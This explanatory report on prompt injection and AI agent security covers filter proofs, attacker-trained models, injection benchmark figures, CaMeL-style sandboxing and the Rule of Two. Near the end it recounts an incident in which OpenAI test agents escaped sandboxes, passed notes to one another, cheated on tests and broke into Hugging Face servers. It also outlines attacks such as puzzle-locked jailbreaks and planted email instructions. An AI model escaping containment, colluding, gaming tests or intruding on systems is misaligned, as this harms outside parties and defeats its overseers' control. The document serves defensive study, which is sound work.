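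Other proofs concern filters. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) show in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can correctly judge all of a model's outputs by their meaning, because a model can output computer programs and no procedure can decide for every program whether it will do some forbidden thing. A filter can still be safe if it may also reject harmless outputs. Rust's compiler similarly rejects some safe programs because it can't establish that they are safe. Rejecting harmless outputs makes the model less useful, and the proof doesn't determine by how much.

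*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have less computing power than the model they protect. Filters are normally weaker in this way because one as powerful as the model would roughly double the running cost. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can open by doing a long calculation that using more computers at once can't speed up much.

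The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. The filter can't distinguish it from a harmless message locked in the same way, so it must pass both or block both. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, as many cryptographers believe, and shows only that some models have this weakness. Ball and colleagues also describe a setting in which no efficient filter can screen the model's answers.

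The owner can still pay for a filter as powerful as the model, or block every message the filter can't read, though that would also block some legitimate encoded files. The model itself can also solve the puzzle, read what is inside and refuse. Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside the model can make it safe, and they favour judgement inside the model. Their result is therefore an argument against external filtering as a way of eliminating manipulation and, if anything, for better training.

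It also applies more directly to jailbreaks than to prompt injection. Someone who wants forbidden information can ask the model to solve the puzzle. In a prompt injection, the attacker must first get the firm's assistant to do a long calculation for a stranger, when it is only supposed to summarise the mail.

Other proofs show that a defence works, but only against narrow types of attack. Some jailbreaks add a string of odd-looking tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. The defence in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) deletes tokens from the end one at a time, up to a limit *d*, and runs the filter on the full prompt and on each shortened version. If the attacker added no more than *d* tokens, one of these *d* + 1 versions is the original request. So if the filter catches the original request, the defence also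 catches the attack, whatever tokens the attacker added.

This guarantee covers only attacks that add at most *d* tokens to the end of a request, so an attacker can escape it by rewording the request instead. The proof depends on a precise description of the attack, and nobody has a comparably precise description of text that misleads a model. Critics of elimination raise the same problem about specifications for software in general.

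### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can also try to find weaknesses before adaptive attackers do by building an adaptive attacker of their own. OpenAI did this for the agent in its Atlas browser. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections, rewarding the model when an attack worked. Before settling on an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would have reasoned and acted. The model then revises the draft and tries again.

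OpenAI believes its access to the agent's private reasoning gives it an advantage over outsiders. Its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's tests with human attackers or in outside reports, including some that led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed, a method called adversarial training. It also uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

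In its ideal form, adversarial training solves

min over *θ* of max over *a* of *L*(*θ*, *a*),

where *θ* stands for the model's weights, *a* for an attack and *L* for the harm that the attack does to a model with those weights. The training looks for the weights that make the worst attack as harmless as possible. If the worst possible attack did no harm at all, manipulation would be impossible. But nobody can search all possible texts for the worst attack, so in practice the maximum covers only what the automated attacker finds. The model learns to resist those attacks and, with luck, others like them.

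The method has produced large improvements. OpenAI later built a more general attacker, GPT-Red, and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that the model became highly resistant to GPT-Red. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often on a benchmark of direct prompt injections as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. In a direct injection, the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions.

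OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, gives some evidence that the model has learnt more than one attacker's habits. In the fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, and Astra still refused at high rates. OpenAI also tried attackers that hold a conversation with the model and adjust to its answers. These attackers weren't used in training either, and were quite different from those that were. Astra did better than earlier models in these conversational tests, which count a model as successful only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

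### The latest measurements

Developers now publish detailed figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers tests with several layers of protection. If a classifier flags a request as related to cyberattacks or biology, the product sends it to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. This "fallback" was active in all the Fable tests below. As an extra safeguard, "probes" inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. "Auto mode" combines the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

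Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran or supplied several of the tests. Its benchmark consists of attacks that people wrote in public competitions and that worked on several models. Its automated attacker, Shade, learns from its successes and failures.

| Model and task | Attacker | Attempts | Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, mixed tasks | Fixed set of 1,804 competition attacks | 15 per scenario | Fallback only | 1.0% estimated chance of at least one success |
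| Fable 5.1, coding | Stronger version of Shade | 200 per scenario | Fallback only | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, coding | Stronger version of Shade | 200 per scenario | Fallback and probes | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, operating a computer by its screen | Shade | 200 per scenario | Fallback, with or without probes | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios |
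| Fable 5.1, browsing | Professional testers' attacks, first developed on Opus 4.7 | 10 per scenario | Fallback only | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, browsing | The same attacks | 10 per scenario | Fallback and auto mode | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect injection | OpenAI's automated GPT-Red tests | Average per query | Not specified | 0.21% of queries |
| GPT-6 Astra, mixed tasks | Fixed set of 1,810 competition attacks | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% estimated chance of at least one success |

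The rows don't show which company's model is more robust, because even the two that use competition attacks differ in the set of attacks and in the safeguards. Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. On the competition attacks, OpenAI's rate fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, and Anthropic's fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, where the malicious text comes from a third party, failures fell from 3.77% of queries to 0.21%. But Astra's training used the GPT-Red approach, so this improvement partly reflects how well it learnt to resist the kind of attacker it was trained against.

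Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but the older model's results are still useful because Anthropic tested it against two attackers of different strength.

Resistance to jailbreaks has also improved. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits new methods of training the model itself, which its product supplements with separate classifiers. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked over 99% of attempts to use one particular jailbreak, the one that had prompted US export controls on the model. This fix targets a known technique, and the figure doesn't measure how the classifier would do against a new one designed to get round it.

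### What happened when the attacker got better

Falling rates could mean that developers are getting close to eliminating manipulation, or only that they have made it harder. Anthropic's coding tests are the best evidence of which is true, because they change the attacker while keeping the scenarios and the number of attempts fixed.

The older version of Shade, an attacker trained by Gray Swan, succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning and no probes. Gray Swan then trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and the new version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same 40 scenarios. The lower rate reflected the limits of the older attacker, and it understated how often a better-trained one would succeed by a factor of more than 30.

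Anthropic calls the test highly permissive. Shade trained on the test scenarios and got 200 attempts at each, whereas a criminal usually doesn't know the details of a firm's set-up and risks detection with every failure. This is a fair reason to expect attacks to succeed less often in practice, though less so for a widely used product, because an attacker can practise on it in private.

Fable 5.1 has the most encouraging result for supporters of elimination. The stronger Shade's attacks all failed on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, and succeeded only when the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. With Opus 5 and Fable 5, some attacks succeeded against the models themselves.

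The true success rate could still be above zero. The classifier had already sent about 64% of requests to the older model, and these may well have included the attacks most likely to succeed. Shade had also practised on earlier Claude models but wasn't trained further to attack Fable 5.1. Even if the 2,826 requests were a fair and independent sample, the true rate could be as high as about 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker with 200 attempts would have a nearly one in five chance of succeeding at least once.

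The episode also shows that adding a safeguard can make a system easier to manipulate. The classifier is meant to stop people from misusing the model for cyberattacks, but in the coding tests it passed most of the work to a model that was much easier to mislead. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### When a higher cost is as good as elimination

A defence can be secure without making attacks impossible if attacks require enough computation. An attacker could in principle guess a modern encryption key, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and each further bit doubles the attacker's work while adding almost nothing to the defender's. People rightly treat this as secure. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence for language models could work in the same way, but they distinguish computation on that scale from a few days on ordinary hardware.

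So far, robustness training looks much more like the few days. Gray Swan overcame most of Opus 5's resistance by training its attacker for longer and on a wider range of attacks. Nobody has found a change to a language model that reliably doubles the attacker's work at little expense to the developer. Both sides pay for much the same thing, computing time to train models. OpenAI notes that its automated attacker improves as the underlying models do. That helps OpenAI test its defences, but outsiders' attackers will improve for the same reason.

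The tests have followed a similar pattern. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models do too well on them for the results to be informative. Anthropic is making the stronger version of Shade its main coding test. Each replacement is harder than the last and exposes failures that the old test no longer did. If manipulation were nearly eliminated, stronger attackers should start to find no successful attacks, even after long training against the target model. The screen-operating test, with two successes in 2,800 attempts, may be the closest anyone has come to that result, but the stronger attacker that Anthropic describes was for coding.

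OpenAI said it hoped to make attacks on Atlas "increasingly difficult and costly", and wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees hard to give. It doesn't claim to be close to eliminating these attacks. Raising attackers' costs is still worthwhile because it stops those who want a quick profit, and reducing failures from 27.0% to 8.5% protects a great many users.

None of the proofs rules out a useful model that strangers can't manipulate, and a new architecture or a better definition of manipulation might make one possible. But no developer has built such a model or shown that training is converging on one. A firm choosing an assistant today should assume that *p* is above zero and estimate it from the strongest attacker anyone has tried, allowing for the next one to be stronger.

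## Whether design can limit what a compromised agent does

If strangers can sometimes mislead the firm's assistant, the firm's losses depend on *q*, the chance that the limits around the assistant fail. The firm could make *q* zero by removing all the assistant's tools, but then the assistant couldn't do anything. Since 2025, researchers have built designs meant to keep *q* small while still letting the agent work.

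### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, compares an agent's model to a program on an ordinary computer. The operating system controls which files each program may open, and its protections have to hold even if a program is hostile. The paper argues that the software around an agent should treat the model the same way.

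On this view, it doesn't matter why a model requests a forbidden action. An attacker may have misled it, it may have made a mistake, or training may have given it a goal nobody intended. Under the paper's definition, no security violation occurs if the monitor blocks the action. By that definition, the firm whose monitor stopped the model from sending the payroll suffered no breach, even though a stranger's email had steered the model.

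Most of the limits that design can place on a compromised agent come from three familiar principles: least privilege, information-flow control and complete mediation, which is Anderson's requirement that the monitor check every action by every route. Least privilege covers only whether the assistant may open the payroll file, so an information-flow rule is needed to stop it from then pasting the salaries into an email.

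An engineer can also remove another permission knowing that everything the policy already forbade will stay forbidden, but nobody can be sure that retraining a model against one attack preserves its resistance to others.

### Eleven attacks on real products

The paper supports its position with eleven attacks that security researchers demonstrated on commercial agents. These five are typical:

| Product | What the attacker's text achieved | What would have limited it |
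|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's app for Mac computers | It entered the app's long-term memory and sent the user's later conversations to the attacker | Keeping outside text out of memory, and limiting which servers the app could contact |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | It leaked secret keys through a network command that the product treated as harmless | Giving the agent only the commands that the task needed |
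| Amp, a coding agent | It changed the agent's own settings so that the attacker's commands ran automatically | Storing the settings where the agent can't edit them |
| Devin, a coding agent | It put the agent's whole file system on a public web address | Restricting a tool meant only for testing |
| Cursor, a code editor | It got the agent to leak passwords and keys from the developer's computer | Letting the agent read only the project's own folders |

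By the paper's count, information-flow control was missing in all eleven cases, least privilege in six and complete mediation in three. In two cases the attacker could tamper with something the system trusted, and in two the design relied too heavily on a person. (The paper's discussion of the ChatGPT and Cursor attacks lists further failures, so these counts are approximate.)

The perfect score for information flow is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one researcher, Johann Rehberger, and most of them end with data leaving the system, so the sample was likely to show that leaks matter. The judgements about which principle would have stopped each attack were also made in hindsight, and nobody rebuilt the products with the missing limits and attacked them again. For several of the attacks, the paper describes a full defence as an unsolved problem.

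Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They attacked four OpenClaw-type personal assistants, which run on the user's own computer and can install new skills for themselves. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities, although one assistant was designed for security and another runs inside a protective wrapper. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context and enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming messages, so anyone who took over that code could also bypass the permissions. Pirch and colleagues conclude that well-known operating-system techniques would fix many of these flaws, but that some abilities of such agents are insecure by design.

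### Sending a report to an address in an email

Later work most often builds on CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL starts from Simon Willison's idea of using two language models. One plans the work without ever reading untrusted text, and the other reads that text but has no tools.

Suppose an employee asks the firm's assistant to send the quarterly report to Maria, a supplier, at the address in her last email.

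**1. Planning.** The planner sees the employee's request and a description of the tools. It hasn't seen Maria's email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, roughly like this:

```
email   = find_latest_email(sender="Maria")
address = ask_reader("Which address does she give?", email, EmailAddress)
report  = open_file("quarterly report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
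```

**2. Running the plan.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planner.

**3. Quarantined reading.** The interpreter gives the email to the second model, the reader. Whatever the email contains, the reader can only return a value, in this case one email address.

**4. Labelling.** The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. The address came from an outside email. The report came from the shared drive, and in this example only staff may read it.

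**5. Checking the policy.** Before the mail tool runs, the interpreter calls a short function called a policy. It takes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The firm's policy might forbid sending staff-only files to an address taken from an outside email. If the policy returns "deny", the interpreter blocks the message or, as TechSpot describes, asks the user to confirm it.

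Suppose an attacker has planted a line in the email telling any assistant to send the payroll as well. The planner has already written the program, and no step in it opens the payroll. The planted line may completely mislead the reader, but the reader cannot add a step to the program.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this guarantee control-flow integrity. Let *u* be the user's request and *v*₁, *v*₂, … the values that the tools return. The plan is a function *π*ᵤ that turns those values into a sequence of tool calls:

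*π*ᵤ(*v*₁, *v*₂, …) = the tools that run, in order.

An attacker may choose some of the values, but the choice of function depends only on trusted information. This guarantee holds however persuasive the email is, because the model that reads the email doesn't write the plan. It is much closer to the guarantee of a parameterised query than anything training has achieved.

### What the attacker can still choose

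An attacker who controls a value can do a good deal of harm without changing the program's plan. For example, the reader might return the attacker's address instead of Maria's, and the program would send the report there. Only the policy can prevent this, so protection depends entirely on how well the policy is written.

If the plan contains choices, the attacker may also be able to pick between them. Suppose the program sends the report at once if Maria's email says it is urgent and otherwise saves a draft. Whoever writes the email decides which happens. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and built fake cookie notices into advertisements. Nearly every website shows a cookie notice, so nearly every plan includes a step for dealing with one. The agent followed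 its plan, clicked on the fake notice and landed on the attacker's site.

A policy is little help when an agent works by clicking on a screen, because a click at a given point might log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious page. Foerster and colleagues instead tried cross-checks, such as comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code or asking a second model. They expect any such defence to be probabilistic, so an attacker who keeps trying may eventually get through. Christodorescu and colleagues point to a more promising design for browsers, called ceLLMate. It checks the messages that the browser sends to a website, where "delete this project" looks different from "open this page".

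CaMeL's labels may also miss some information flows. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies information leaks in CaMeL's tracking and notes that CaMeL has no soundness theorem, which would prove that its labels catch every flow they should.

The guarantee can disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One took the user's request, one searched a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

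The first two agents kept to their plans. But the first agent put the summary, including the planted line, into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner then added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider. Although each agent had kept its own guarantee, the system as a whole had none. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this weakness exists in any such hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data.

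The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives the agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data that a tool returned. In 949 simulated attacks on each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL.

### The price in usefulness

A planner that can't see tool outputs will sometimes write a plan that doesn't work, because it has to write the code that processes those outputs in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of each tool's output format before CaMeL was useful on their tests. They measured the remaining loss of usefulness on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents.

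*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with nine other defences on five models, most of them small. Some of the nine are less strict than CaMeL. Progent and DRIFT restrict the agent to actions they derive from the user's request. ROPE allows a sensitive value, such as a payee, into a tool call only if it traces back to the user.

| Design | Test | Drop in tasks completed when nobody is attacking |
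|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in each agent | AssetOpsBench | 21.6 percentage points on average; 13.4 for the two strongest models |
| Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench | 24.8 points on average; about 14 for the two strongest models |
| DRIFT | AgentDojo | 18 points for GPT-4o-mini; 25 for Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Progent and ROPE | AgentDojo | At most 7 points |

Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also significantly slower than lighter defences. Progent is a lighter alternative. With GPT-4o-mini, an attacker who rewrote each attack over six rounds succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent and 7.7% against one protected by Progent.

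CaMeL seems to reduce performance less as models improve, since stronger planners write better programs. The two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost much less performance than the average. But each figure is based on 112 tasks, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The benefit may fall as well. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so a firm that judged by this test would see no benefit in adopting the design. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against that conclusion, because the attacks came from a fixed benchmark and stronger attackers have succeeded against every leading model. A firm that adopted CaMeL would be gaining protection against attacks that are not yet in any benchmark.

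Agents that work by looking at a screen lose much more performance. They normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one, so a planner that works everything out in advance has to anticipate every pop-up and failed click. Foerster and colleagues' plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models.

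For some requests, an agent can't plan its actions in advance. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much the user leaves open. "Change my address" followed by the address leaves nothing open. "Pay the bill in this file" leaves the amount and the payee to the file. "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" leaves the actions themselves to the list. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on to-do requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the other two kinds.

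Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at 11% or less on all three kinds of request. But for many of the open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT limited the agent to read-only tools, so it was safe partly because it couldn't do what the user had asked.

Losses like these push firms to loosen the limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure (*p* in the formula for expected loss) and the damage it could do, or its "blast radius" (*L*). Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the blast radius keeps growing as agents get more access. Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected outright a year earlier.

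### Labels that spread

Information-flow control has a cost of its own. When a model reads several documents and writes something, nobody can tell which of them influenced which words. The only safe assumption is that the output carries every label of every input:

label(output) = label(input 1) ∪ label(input 2) ∪ … ∪ label(input *k*).

The symbol ∪ means that the sets of labels are merged, so labels accumulate and never drop off. If one email in ten carries a label that forbids forwarding, a summary of 20 emails has an 88% chance of inheriting that label, even if it uses nothing from the restricted emails. If the assistant keeps notes from one task to the next, soon almost everything it writes is labeled both confidential and untrusted, and the software must either block everything or ignore the labels. Security researchers call this label explosion.

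CaMeL slows the spread of a compromise by having the model read one email at a time and storing each answer separately. This works for finding an address, but not for a request like "summarise this morning's mail", where the user wants the model to combine the emails.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists several approaches that are still being researched. Engineers might replace yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much an input affected an output. They might remove an input, run the model again and see whether its actions change. But an estimate can be wrong, and an attacker would look for text that influences the model more than the estimate suggests.

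The older solution is to let someone with authority make exceptions, either by releasing a particular piece of confidential data or by accepting a particular piece of outside data as trustworthy for one purpose. Digital signatures may help them decide which exceptions to make, but a signature shows only whose credentials signed a document. If a criminal has taken over Maria's mailbox, emails sent from it will still carry her genuine signature.

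### From an English request to a policy

All of these designs enforce a policy. An agent's proper permissions change with each request, so someone has to keep translating English into precise rules.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out what a correct translation would require. Let *N* be the instructions in natural language and *P* the formal policy. The two should agree on every decision in every situation the agent could reach:

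*P* allows action *a* in situation *s* if and only if *N* permits *a* in *s*.

Nobody can check this condition, because *N* has no exact meaning. Suppose the firm's instruction is "don't share sensitive information with clients". A client's own contract is sensitive, but she is entitled to see it. A harmless price list may become sensitive once the firm starts negotiating a discount with one of her competitors. A policy language can't express "sensitive" until somebody lists what counts, and the list would have to cover situations nobody at the firm has thought about.

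According to the paper, imperfect agreement would be acceptable if someone could bound the disagreement, but how to do that is an open problem. Most existing systems use a language model to translate the English and don't validate the result.

Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT can catch some errors before any tool runs. It maps every order in which the steps of CaMeL's plan could run and checks the map against the policy. In their example, a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects an important computer from the network. If some path through the plan disconnects the computer before approval, CaMeLoT finds that path and gives it to the planner to repair. The check proves that the plan obeys the policy, but it is still up to the team to make sure the policy matches what they meant.

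A sensible rule can easily block a legitimate task, as another of the paper's examples shows. One policy forbids direct messages to recipients whose address comes from an untrusted source. Read strictly, it forbids a sample plan in the same paper, which looks up Bob's address in a chat channel and sends him the time of a meeting.

### Asking the user

When the policy is too strict, the system usually asks the user to decide. The employee sees a message such as "Send the quarterly report to this address?"

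She is badly placed to do so. She asked the assistant to find Maria's address because she didn't know it, so she may not notice that the address in the message is wrong. If the assistant asks for her approval 40 times a day, she also answers about 10,000 requests in a working year. If one of those comes from an attack, she has to recognise it after approving thousands of harmless ones.

The eleven case studies show other ways approval can fail. Claude Code required human approval for many risky commands, but its designers had left one off the list. Cursor lets developers switch off confirmations for convenience, and the attack on it worked only if they had done so. For an attack on ChatGPT's web-browsing agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rejects asking users to confirm every page the agent visits, because they lack the expertise and patience.

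Approval works better when it is rare and the user can answer the question. A user can answer "Did you want to send a staff-only file outside the firm?" because she knows what she wanted. The paper cites recent work on planners that need to ask less often because they avoid untrusted data where they can.

### The Rule of Two

Meta proposed a much simpler test in 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison (2025) discussed in *Prompt injection*, a series of posts on his blog. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three abilities:

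- It can process untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The payroll assistant reads outside mail, opens the shared drive and sends messages. An agent that needs all three abilities shouldn't act without supervision. The firm can fix this by removing any one of them, for instance by letting the assistant write drafts but not send them.

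A manager can apply the rule in an afternoon, without labels, a policy language or a special interpreter. It handles label explosion by treating everything in a session as suspect as soon as the session includes any untrusted text.

The rule is crude for the same reason. The employee's request to send a report to the address in Maria's email needs all three abilities, so under the Rule of Two a person must supervise the task. CaMeL may also end up asking the employee, but only one question about one address, and it guarantees that nothing has opened the payroll in the meantime. It wouldn't need to ask at all about a request its policy allows, such as sending Maria a public brochure.

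Two abilities can also be enough to do harm. An agent that reads strangers' text and can post on the firm's public website can embarrass the firm without access to private data. Two agents that each follow the rule may also break it together. If one reads outside mail and passes a summary to another that can open the shared drive and send messages, the pair has all three abilities. The attack on the three CaMeL agents used this kind of gap.

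Other simple designs also give up generality on purpose. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes a paper whose patterns prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". A firm that wants an agent for one job, such as sorting invoices into folders, loses little from this limit, but it poorly suits the general-purpose assistants that AI companies most want to sell.

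### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

So far the attacker has been an outsider who tries to mislead the model. A capable agent could also attack the limits on what it can do, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect their full abilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox, and many of the sandboxes were meant to have no access to the internet or to one another. But the agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that supplied packages. OpenAI's technical report describes the controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on how the company understood the threat at the time.

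Many sandboxes shared that service, agents could write to it, and it had its own connection to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving notes for one another there in May, and by the end of that month some had also used the service to reach the internet. OpenAI rebuilt it after an outage in early July and resumed its tests. Within about a day, the agents had found new ways to exchange notes and reach the internet.

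The agents were trying to cheat. One test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes were among those 198. Agents looked for the answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. Agents later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

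Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. It described the attack as unlike anything it had handled before (Bailey, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, 2026). It attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents that had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

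Nobody outside OpenAI had misled these models, so this wasn't a prompt injection, but it tests the same limits because an agent misled by a stranger would have the same skills. The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO". Others read the notes and refused to take part. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), sees here the two halves of a worm: a message that hijacks an agent, and an agent that carries the message to the next one.

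### Whether containment failed or was incomplete

One reading of the incident is that containment fails in the same way as prevention. A sandbox is software, and models are now good at finding flaws in software. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* takes the incident as a sign that powerful AI systems may be hard to contain. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who let the model GPT-5.6-Cyber try to escape from an ordinary virtual machine, a simulated computer often used as a sandbox. The model escaped often enough to convince the tester that such a machine can't hold a modern agent with hacking skills.

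If this reading is right, *q* rises with the ability of the model behind the barrier, so it isn't a fixed property of the barrier. The firm might then buy a better model that strangers mislead less often but that does more damage when they succeed.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that OpenAI applied the principles incompletely. OpenAI blocked direct connections, but mediation wasn't complete because the package service could connect on the agents' behalf. Agents could write to shared storage, which let information pass between sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. Agents that needed only software packages could use the same access to reach the whole internet, which gave them more privilege than the task required.

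The facts support this reply best for the early stages. When agents first left notes for one another, they used access that OpenAI had given them and exploited no flaw. An engineer with a diagram of the system could have found that route without knowing anything about language models. OpenAI had also removed other layers of defence. In later tests, adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

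The reply is weaker for the later stages, when agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service. That service had become part of the trusted computing base, and it was far too big for the complete analysis that Anderson's third requirement demands. The paper concedes that containment is hard when it depends on large, general-purpose services. But those services make agents useful, which is why OpenAI had kept this one.

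The reply also has a logical weakness. After any escape, someone can find a principle that the designers didn't fully apply. If every escape is explained that way, no incident could show that the principles don't work.

To tell the two readings apart, designers would have to publish the list of trusted components, the routes they claim to have closed and the assumptions they rely on before letting a capable model attack the system for weeks. Escapes through a route missing from the list would support the paper, while an escape through a small component that met every stated requirement would support the sceptics.

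Running the same model against a large virtual machine and a small verified monitor would help test the paper's argument. If the argument is right, the model should escape the small monitor far less often, and a stronger model should do little better against it. If each new generation of models broke the small monitor too, containment would look much like the defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated. Testers would also have to report how much useful work the agent could do while contained, because an agent without tools is easy to contain.

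Some results already have roughly this form. Every attack that succeeded against agents individually protected by CaMeL did so by passing text from one agent to another, which CaMeL's guarantee did not cover. The bugs in the verified compression library lean-zip were also outside what its proofs covered. Both results support the paper's argument. But the attacks on CaMeL were a fixed set that tried to mislead the models, and none tried to break the interpreter.

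OpenAI has since made the right kind of commitment. It says it has built its new controls so that a compromise of one workload or one supporting service can't by itself give agents unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. The claim would be disproved if an agent got out by compromising a single service.

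## Harms that cannot be undone

Even a well-designed barrier may fail, and how much that matters depends on whether anyone can reverse the damage. If a firm's AI assistant deletes a folder, the firm can restore last night's backup, but if the assistant emails the folder to a stranger, the firm can't get the information back, however quickly it notices.

After the barriers have failed, an owner who aims for survivability can keep a loss bearable through recall, such as reversing a payment, or compensation, such as buying a new server. Some harms can be neither recalled nor compensated for. For these, no later action can reduce *L* in the expected-loss formula, so the owner can only lower *p* or *q*.

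This suggests a test for choosing between the goals. The owner identifies the event that nobody could reverse or make good, and aims to eliminate that event. It often happens after the compromise. In the payroll example, it happens when the file leaves the firm, so the firm needs a mail tool that never sends the file, but it can tolerate a model that strangers sometimes mislead. The test is less helpful when harm follows compromise almost immediately, or when every available defence only makes the harm less likely.

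### Stolen weights

The weights of a leading model are expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights could run the model without restrictions or monitoring. The report cites past leaks of models made by Meta and the French company Mistral, and counts at least one of these leaks as the irreversible loss of a leading model.

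The size of a model's weights gives the defender more time to notice a theft in progress. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the company limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the copy takes more than 18 days. The same limit would delay a one-megabyte payroll file by less than a second. It would not protect the methods engineers use to build better models, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out.

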